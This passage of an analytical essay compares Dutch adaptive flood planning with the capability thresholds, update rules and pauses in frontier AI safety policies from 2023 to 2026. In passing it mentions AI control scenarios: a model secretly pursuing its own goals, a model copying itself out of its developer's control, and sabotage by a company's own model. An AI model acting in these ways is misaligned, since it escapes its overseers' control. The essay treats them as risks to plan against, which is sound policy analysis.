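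This conclusion may be less final than it sounds. The dates depend on how long the barriers will last, and ENW had complained in February that the timelines report did not show whether its statements about the Maeslant barrier's technical life came from engineering reports or from interviews. The conclusion also covers only flood safety. The ministry expects the barriers to close more often once the sea rises by 60 centimetres, which will affect shipping and tidal habitats. If the government adopted a limit on closures as an objective, sea level rise could determine the date after all.

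One part of the method worked as its designers had hoped. In 2019 the programme chose to study fixed amounts of sea-level rise, from 0.5 to 5 metres, because climate scenarios change so often. By the time it finished, there was news of a narrower range of emissions scenarios, but the minister could tell parliament that the findings still stood and only the expected dates would shift.

The tipping points themselves can still change, so a review has to cover them as well as the readings. Earlier work had found that gravity could no longer drain all the water from the IJsselmeer after 0.65 metres of sea-level rise. The minister's letter gives 0.8 to 1 metre as the point at which the dam there depends entirely on pumps. The two figures may describe slightly different conditions, but a planner who had treated the first as permanent would now have to explain the second.

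### The review of 2026

The Delta Commissioner presented the programme's second six-yearly review on 7 September 2026. According to the summary in HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, the country has to adapt faster and can't continue on its present course. This conclusion is much stronger than the one in the minister's letter about the barriers, mainly because the review covers fresh water and land use as well as the sea.

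For flood protection, the changes are mostly about preparation. Deltaprogramma (2026), the national plan for 2027, continues work on dikes and sand supply, and provides for reserving land along all the large waters for stronger defences. It also calls for timely preparation for the end of the barriers' life. It describes a new development agenda, with an attached research agenda, for choices that are not yet due. These agendas do not yet amount to triggers, but they make later decisions part of the government's work.

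For fresh water, the plan calls for immediate changes in how people use land. According to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), the commissioner told the cabinet that the previous summer's drought, with its water shortages and advancing salt, had again shown how vulnerable the country is. Droughts come late as evidence, but they are easier to explain to a cabinet than a trend in ten rivers.

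This review began because it was scheduled, not because a trigger had been reached. In theory, reassessment should happen whenever important news arrives, but De Jong had expected a fixed schedule to help in practice, and the 2026 review gives that expectation some support. Officials have to reach a conclusion when a date is set, but they can respond to a signal with one study after another if no response has been agreed.

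Planners now have a clearer objective for fresh water than when they first tried to set triggers. The national goal is for shortages to occur no more than once in 20 years, according to *The Impact of Extreme Sea Level Rise on the National Strategies*. Planners could use that limit to estimate the river flow at which the present measures stop being enough.

### London and New Zealand

London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, is a clearer example of a plan whose dates moved. It requires monitoring of ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the flood defences, and a full review every ten years. After the first review, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

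If the work takes 15 years (an illustrative figure), the authorities must now start it by 2035 instead of 2050. This change came from comparing the plan with new evidence, but it was made in a scheduled review of the whole plan, and the measure stayed the same. It is therefore better evidence for regular reassessment than for automatic triggers.

New Zealand put the pathways method into its national guidance for coastal councils in 2017. Experience there suggests that publishing instructions is not enough to get people to use the method. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to planning methods, draws on New Zealand flood planning to explain that the people affected have to support the process and take part in it, and that local "knowledge brokers", who connect researchers with officials, can help. For the use of games to develop pathways, the guide cites Lawrence and Haasnoot, among others,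 who studied in 2017 what had helped the method catch on. In one such game, players draw up a water plan for a river and see how their decisions turn out.

Games and brokers can lead councils to write an adaptive plan, but they don't show what a council will do when it reaches a trigger for moving a street of houses. It is also too early to find out on much of that coast. In the six places Stephens and colleagues studied, the median date for even the early signal was 2030.

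### Postponement, lock-in and money

Critics worry that an adaptive plan gives politicians a respectable way to put off hard choices. In 2025 the minister wrote to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that it was not yet possible or necessary to judge whether the long-term options for sea-level rise were socially feasible. The ministry can fairly reply that the present flood strategy can last a long time, and that choosing now might mean building the wrong thing at great expense.

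According to ENW, the public debate before a change of strategy may affect the timing more than construction does. If the debate took 15 years (again an illustrative figure) and planning and construction took 30, the country would have had to start the debate in 2025 to replace a barrier by 2070. Waiting keeps a plan flexible only if someone has worked out when the waiting must end and is keeping the later options available until then.

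Construction by others can remove those options in the meantime. The commissioner warned in Deltaprogramma (2024) that investors and authorities were still launching plans the country might regret, because they left too little room to store water or needed fresh water that the area might not have. Each project can look sensible by itself, and its backers aren't responsible for the pathway it blocks.

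Officials have started to respond. In December 2024, they agreed to update the strips of land reserved beside the main flood defences. Three dike projects have also tested designs that engineers can extend later under different climate scenarios. Both steps keep options open at modest cost, but keeping land reserved can be hard to justify when a town needs houses and the sea has not yet risen.

Paying for options is harder still when money is short for the work already planned. During a debate in the Tweede Kamer (2026), one member said the Delta Fund, which pays for the programme, had too little money for its work up to 2039. According to *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the commissioner wants the country to spend at least 2% of its national income on water, up from about 1% (just over €11 billion a year), though even that would not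 prevent all the damage.

Delays also affect the triggers. *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), a report by the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), found that nearly three quarters of the fresh-water measures it examined from 2015 to 2021 ran late. The court found that the delays made measures more expensive and let damage accumulate, and that the minister gave too little direction. If planners set a trigger on the assumption that a supply channel takes 8 years, and it takes 12, the channel will be four years late even if the trigger fires on time. Planners should therefore base lead times on how long past projects took, which the court's findings suggest will be longer than the official schedules.

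Changes of government add to the difficulty. The Dutch elect a new parliament at least every four years, so at least one election falls between any two six-yearly reviews, and the ministers who receive a warning may not be the ones who have to pay for the response. The programme's latest answer is an agenda for writing its agreements into national, provincial, municipal and water authority policies. This makes it harder for a new minister to drop a measure by forgetting about it, but a government that no longer wants to pay can still change the objective.

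## 2023 to 2026: thresholds and update rules in AI safety policies

Dutch planners drew up later measures but seldom set the threshold for starting one, whereas AI developers began with thresholds. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied stronger safeguards to its models' capabilities. OpenAI (2023), the developer of ChatGPT, followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

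Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of capability with the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. In the planners' terms, each level was a tipping point for the existing safeguards, and the next set of safeguards was the next measure on the pathway.

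The promise to pause meant Anthropic could stop training a model while it finished its safeguards, whereas Dutch engineers can't stop the sea while they finish a dike. Slow work on safeguards would then delay the company and cost it money without putting anyone at greater risk. However, a pause helps only with risks that come from changes in the model. If attackers get better tools, a model already on the market becomes more dangerous even if its developer has stopped training.

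### A margin nobody could measure

The first policy also allowed for lead time. Anthropic was to test a model whenever its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold. The tests had to show that the model was still a factor of six below the threshold. A model that only just passed could grow fourfold before the next test, and would then still be below the threshold by a factor of

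6 / 4 = 1.5

Anthropic was also to test every three months, to catch gains from better prompting and tools.

Anthropic gave up the sixfold buffer in October 2024. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. The company now had to argue, without a fixed number, that a model was far enough from the threshold. One round of tests had also finished three days late, and Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

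Each change has a good reason, but together they weaken the policy, because Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests at the same time as it stopped specifying the margin. A longer interval requires a larger margin. If better prompting and tools doubled a model's effective compute every three months (an invented rate), testing every three months would require at least a twofold margin, and testing every six months a fourfold one.

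In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to design the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, because dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. Work on the next trigger could therefore wait until after the current one fired, whereas the old promise had required it to start beforehand.

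### The switch of May 2025

Anthropic had also begun to prepare its next measure, and in October 2024 it published a non-binding description of the safeguards for its third safety level. They included controls on who could use the model, classifiers (smaller programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), slower monitoring of past conversations, and a quick response to new jailbreaks.

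Anthropic put AI Safety Level 3 into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer clearly rule this out.

This is a clearer case of switching than any in the Dutch programme. Anthropic had written down the condition and described the next measure seven months before adopting it. By acting before it was certain the condition had been met, it accepted more false alarms in return for fewer missed adaptations, which is sensible when a missed adaptation could help somebody build a weapon.

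Eight days before the measure was due, Anthropic narrowed it by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who might steal the model, from the threats that its new security had to withstand. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees were capable of theft. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a requirement to correct it or because it was about to miss it.

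### The policies side by side

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff measure | Help with chemical and biological weapons, capacity for sabotage, automation of AI research | Help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Help with weapons, hacking, manipulation, automation of AI research, ability to undermine human control |
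| Value that triggers action | A capability described in words, or a doubled pace of AI progress | "High" or "Critical" capability, described in words | A "critical capability level", described in words |
| Margin or early warning | No fixed margin, but an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one | A preset score on automated tests leads to closer study | An alert threshold, set to fire before a model can reach the critical level between tests |
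| Prepared response | Stronger security, logging and testing; a delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | A response plan, which may include a pause |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What reopens a past assessment | A new risk report every three to six months | A major change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as publishing its weights | Attacks or threats that staff discover after release |
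| Triggers about the model | All four thresholds, though one can also concern progress across models | Both levels in all three areas | All critical capability levels |
| Triggers about the outside world | Rivals' capabilities and safeguards | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | New threats, with no set value |

Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the closest to a planner's trigger, because staff have to work out how far a model could improve before they next test it. But the threshold only allows for the time between tests. If the safeguards take longer than that to build, the alert will come too late, and the company would have to use its option to pause.

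Nearly all the triggers concern the model. No company specifies how far any outside condition, other than rivals' actions, must change before its assessment of a released model lapses. For instance, no threshold in these policies refers to the release of a free program that lets a model retry failed attacks. The company would take the program into account only if someone there noticed it and decided that it mattered, or if the next scheduled report covered it.

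Scheduled reports can find such problems late. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk after it disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. The company had wrongly assumed that a safeguard was working, while outside conditions had not changed. This is a good reason to monitor the premises inside a safety case as well as the external ones.

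### Removing a threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) highlighted the removal in its headline. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that other parts of its safety work could deal with it.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework defined a critical level of persuasion, at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief they would normally resist. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz agrees that society has to respond to some of the risk from persuasion, but argues that OpenAI is still responsible for its own models. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation.

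Two companies with broadly similar models disagreed about whether the same ability belonged on the list. This resembles the choice of a flood standard, which engineers can't settle by measurement. But parliament sets the Dutch flood standard, while an AI developer decides which of its own failures count.

The same revision improved other parts of the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible and welcomes its attention to the risk that a model might misbehave while OpenAI is using it internally. But it also argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards would work. Even a clear threshold may achieve little if almost any response will satisfy it.

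### When rivals lack safeguards

OpenAI also wrote that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The press report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for such an adjustment. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

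Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Google DeepMind also presents its security levels as recommendations for the field, arguing that one company's security achieves little if other companies do not match it.

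Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The promises will therefore rarely lead to a delay, and are probably worth less than they appear to be.

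The argument from rivals is stronger for some risks than for others. An attacker who can choose between two equally capable models will use the one without safeguards, so the safeguards on the other prevent little. But if the model without safeguards is weaker, safeguards on the stronger one still prevent attacks that require its extra capability.

For the risk that a company's own model sabotages its work, the argument largely fails, because a careless rival adds a danger without removing the first one. Suppose each of two developers runs a 1% yearly risk of such an event, independently of the other (the figures are invented). The yearly chance of at least one event is

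1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

A developer that reduces its own risk to almost nothing cuts the total by half, whatever its rival does.

Anthropic makes it harder to rely quietly on comparisons with other developers. If a decision to go ahead depends largely on such comparisons, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report. The company also commits to saying publicly when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky.

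### A threshold for the speed of research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries that progress could become so fast that all the other dangers would develop before anyone was ready. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it met if it saw AI progress reach twice its normal rate, or expected it to, plausibly in large part because of automation, and more acceleration was likely to follow.

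"Double" has a specific meaning here. Progress is at twice the normal rate when one year brings as much of it as two normal years. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by g, a year at double speed multiplies it by

g × g = g²

Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a total factor of 9. A year at double speed would bring a factor of 81. Doubling the speed of progress is a much larger change than doubling what each researcher gets done, because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double its output.

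Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly since adding it in 2024. In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold refers to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it said the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. The tools would have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been without them, but the trend would give little reason to expect further acceleration. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

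That revision is defensible, because the threshold is meant to detect research that keeps getting faster. But it took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that Anthropic's next assessment covered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the change near the beginning, so readers could at least see that the company had changed the threshold shortly before assessing itself against it.

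### A reading on the line

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

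METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR's own estimate shows why it was so hard to decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives it as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. The baseline is not quite the one in Anthropic's policy, but the numbers illustrate the problem. The midpoint of that range in terms of ratios is

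√(1.3 × 3) ≈ 1.97

If the uncertainty is symmetrical on that scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is close to one half, so using this estimate to decide whether the pace had passed 2 would be little better than guessing.

Under the rule that Raso and colleagues proposed for the Afsluitdijk, planners in this position should look for a better signpost or stop relying on the trigger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their computing power. These candidate signposts are closer to the cause than a trend in finished models, and may change earlier. The policy also raises the possibility of earlier, more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses, which Haasnoot and colleagues recommend when signals are weak.

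### Met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A week before the announcement, Anthropic had added to an earlier version of the filing that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

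Acting on an expectation fits the planners' method well. By the time test results show that research has sped up, the research behind those results is finished, so a developer that waits for them has already used up some of its lead time. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason given the threshold's purpose, but the redactions leave readers few means of testing the report's conclusion.

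Anthropic had already begun some of the prepared measures, launching its research projects on ambitious security by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. Starting early was sensible, but it makes it harder to tell what effect the trigger itself had. In the filing, Anthropic says only that it is evaluating the implications. The policy does, however, require outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers models above this threshold.

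In *Anthropic Risk Report*, written in August, the commentator Mowshowitz predicted that a developer would change a threshold or get around it if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would act anyway if a model was obviously dangerous without crossing one. The July revision gives the first prediction some support, since Anthropic narrowed a threshold it was approaching. The November decision counts against that prediction, because Anthropic could have gone on arguing that the evidence was unclear.

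OpenAI reached one of its thresholds in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after several days of tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in hacking. It published this conclusion the next day. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, so an early warning matters more than at the High level. Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI treated uncertainty about a model's abilities as a reason to act.

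### When the law reopens an assessment

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to the Dutch method than any of the companies' policies do. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, developers give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold.

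That is a requirement to write down a tipping point. Developers then have to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
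- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into other systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, or much better methods of testing have appeared.

The free program that lets a chatbot retry failed attacks could meet several of these conditions, even though the developer did not make the program and the model's weights have not changed. Near misses also count under the code, as they do for Dutch planners.

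A developer that deliberately changes its model has to finish the update before it offers the changed version. For other changes, the code allows a reasonable time after the developer becomes aware of them. In addition to these updates triggered by changes, the code requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

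Even so, it doesn't require developers to choose a trigger value early enough to leave time for the next measure, as the planners' method does. They only have to name the conditions. The terms "reasonable grounds" and "materially" also leave much to the developer's judgement. The full reports go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has listed useful conditions or vague ones.

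The frontier AI laws in California and New York set out no general duty to reassess an unchanged model when the world around it changes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

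The Californian law addresses unannounced changes to safety frameworks more directly than the European code does. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can still loosen a threshold, but it must disclose the change. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match the Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of those practices.

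### Three interventions in 2026

The most visible restrictions of 2026 did not result from written thresholds. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its ability to hack, and gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

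No threshold in Anthropic's policy applied. The July 2026 version has none for hacking, and the changelog mentions no removal of one since April. People noticed a danger missing from their list and acted on it. They also used the time, and in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In effect, Anthropic followed a pathway with two measures, restricted access and then safeguards, but had not written it down beforehand. A less cautious company with the same policy could have released the model in April without breaking any rule on hacking.

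The second intervention came from the government. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement under which officials could examine top models before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. A Lawfare analysis published in October concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

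This was a fast and effective response, but no published trigger explains it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models had failed an existing standard or what had changed nineteen days later, and other developers can't learn from the case which conditions to monitor. By contrast, the owner of a Dutch dike can look up its signal value and what happens when the dike reaches it.

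The third intervention is the hardest to classify. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, and outlines possible legislation to make them do so.

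The delay came only twenty days after Anthropic declared its research threshold met. The threshold may have influenced the company's leaders, but it did not require them to pause. The written plan for that threshold consists of security projects, record-keeping, tests and reports. The policy requires a delay only in the two competitive situations described earlier and otherwise lets Anthropic pause when it sees fit, so the simplest reading is that its leaders chose to do so.

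The delay also has no clear condition for ending. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That sets a date for the decision but no threshold for progress. Anthropic may soon have to be more specific. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company had already planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January.

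## 2023 to 2026: arguments for and against adaptive plans for AI

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it did not specify what progress would end the delay. Advocates of adaptive planning want companies and governments to settle such conditions in advance, as water planners try to do. The main objections are that AI, unlike rising water, can improve in jumps and is usually measured by the company that builds it.

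### Planning without a forecast

Governments tend to prepare for the dangers they consider most likely or most harmful. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that a plan built around one forecast rarely suits the emergency that follows. They want governments to work out what they would need to be able to do in many different futures, and say that nobody has yet seriously applied this kind of planning to AI.

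Lempert, who works on Robust Decision Making at RAND, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that experts who make predictions in a fast-changing world can lose the public's trust, because events are sure to surprise them. Predictions can also deepen political disputes. According to Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*, people embrace the ones that best justify the solutions they already prefer. In slides for a talk, Lempert therefore starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. People can then agree on what to do while still disagreeing about the future, much as the IJsselmeer researchers hoped that groups with different values would accept the same first step. Lempert's paper is about rapid change in general, so it supports the approach more than any particular use of it for AI.

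Writers on online AI safety forums have made a more specific proposal, which is to simulate tens of thousands of futures using computer models of how companies, governments and users might behave. Think tanks would look for policies that work in most of these futures and attach signposts to the conditions under which those policies fail. The writers concede that governments and companies may hide the relevant signs until it is too late to prepare, and that think tanks sharing a model would also share its mistakes. A more basic difficulty is that nobody has equations for an AI company's response to a rival that are as reliable as those for water flowing over a dike.

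### Laws that wait for a measured effect

Legislators could also pass laws now that take effect only if AI has a particular result. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* uses employment as an example. One set of laws could increase unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if many people lost their jobs, while another could improve sick leave and cut subsidies to companies if employment grew. Some rules would work on a sliding scale, such as limits on children's use of AI that tighten as evidence grows that it harms their education.

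Skladany expects such laws to let governments act before a problem becomes hard to stop, make politicians think through several outcomes, and tell companies in advance when the rules will change. The laws would also shorten what planners call the lead time. In a hypothetical case where a parliament takes two years to pass a law and an agency takes six months to apply it, having the law already in place would cut the response time from thirty months to six.

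It is difficult to know whether AI caused the effect that triggers a legal response. Unemployment, for example, also rises in an ordinary recession. The cause hardly matters if the response is to pay higher benefits, because people who lose their jobs need the money either way. It matters much more if the response is to ban a type of model, since a false alarm would take away a useful product. *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, an opinion article in the Financial Times, suggests that courts could settle disputes about whether a triggering event has occurred. A court would be more independent than a company, but a long case could delay the response that the law was supposed to speed up.

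Triggers based on effects are also unsuitable for catastrophes. A government can compensate people after they lose their jobs, but a law that takes effect only after an engineered virus has killed people comes too late. Skladany accepts this and suggests that some bans might depend on what models can do. AI companies' own if-then commitments also depend on capabilities, but Skladany considers them insufficient because they don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and let a private company decide what is safe enough.

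Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, are less keen on exact triggers. They argue that detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency, and that open-ended standards may work better because regulators can respond to surprises. This is a fair point, but the Dutch experience with river flows suggests that officials with no agreed value at which to act may simply commission another study. *Evidence-First Regulation* offers a partial remedy, with scheduled reviews that compare a rule's original assumptions with later evidence. The reviews are not binding, so no one would have to respond if they revealed a failed assumption.

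### Safety cases that come close

No published AI safety case appears to use adaptation tipping points, although several proposals contain parts of the idea. The closest concerns robots. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks engineers to specify five things for each condition they monitor:

- the assumption or constraint at stake
- the signal they will use and how often it updates
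- the threshold at which the assumption no longer holds
- the required response and its deadline
- who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event

This is almost a complete trigger, but it lacks a pathway of later measures. The deadline serves the same purpose as a planner's lead time.

Safety engineers also have a tradition of dynamic safety cases, which they update while a system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an approach in which engineers link indicators to particular safety claims, and a reading outside the limits refutes the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that this will be hard for the largest AI systems, because live data could overwhelm the people who have to check it and there are no common standards or tools for revising an argument automatically.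 A developer who only wants to know when one premise has failed would need just a few signposts.

An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows why a safety case should state the condition under which it fails. DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it was not good enough at acting unnoticed or at understanding its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that some of the missing abilities also make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. The reviewers wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid, which is in effect a tipping point, and they recommend that reviewers ask how long any such case should hold.

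Developers would first have to list their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives only half marks to a developer that acknowledged its safety cases would need many assumptions but did not state them.

### A registry of if-then plans

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes the most developed proposal for applying adaptive planning to AI. Company safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, and Mengesha credits them with clear triggers. But each trigger is internal to one company and covers one type of hazard, so the triggers don't fit emergencies that cross those boundaries. For example, a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model might copy itself out of its company's control but fail to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is.

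Outsiders also can't see how a company's leaders would weigh their options, even when they can read that the company will act once a model reaches some level. Companies, cloud providers and officials might therefore not discuss their plans with one another until a crisis. Other fields have tried to prevent this. Countries have agreed to report certain disease outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents so that they don't have to argue about terms during one.

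Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with rotating members chooses a set of scenarios and the harms each could cause.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file if-then plans. Each plan gives the threshold for acting, the action, and the money or staff set aside for it.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and overlaps. It might find, for instance, that four developers are relying on the same cloud provider to shut down a runaway model, and that the provider has no plan to do so.
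4. Participants practise their responses, and the panel revises the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.

A public body would run the registry. The scenarios could be public, while only the participants and the authority could read the detailed responses. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or computing power. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if their own trigger occurred and they failed to act.

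### Why an uncertain threshold weakens cooperation

Mengesha supports the proposal with experiments that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2014. Players in games modelled on climate change had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold for catastrophe, although they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate.

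For example, suppose ten companies would each lose €20 million in a disaster. Together they can prevent it by spending at least €100 million on safeguards, and each has promised €10 million. None of them gains by backing out, because a company that did would save €10 million and lose €20 million.

Now suppose that the amount needed could be anything from €50 million to €150 million, with every value equally likely. The companies can still guarantee their safety if each spends €15 million, which is less than the disaster would cost it. But a company that backs out reduces the total from €150 million to €135 million, so the chance of disaster rises only from 0 to 15%. Its expected loss is

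0.15 × €20 million = €3 million

It has saved €15 million, so it is €12 million better off. All ten companies can make this calculation, and if they all act on it, the disaster is certain.

Mengesha attributes the collapse to doubt about what others will do, which a registry could reduce. In this example, however, a company gains by backing out even if it is sure the other nine will keep their promises, so publishing the plans in a registry would not be enough. The bond could solve the problem if a company that broke its promise lost more than €12 million. A real bond might have to be larger, because a company that skips its safeguards may also win customers from the others.

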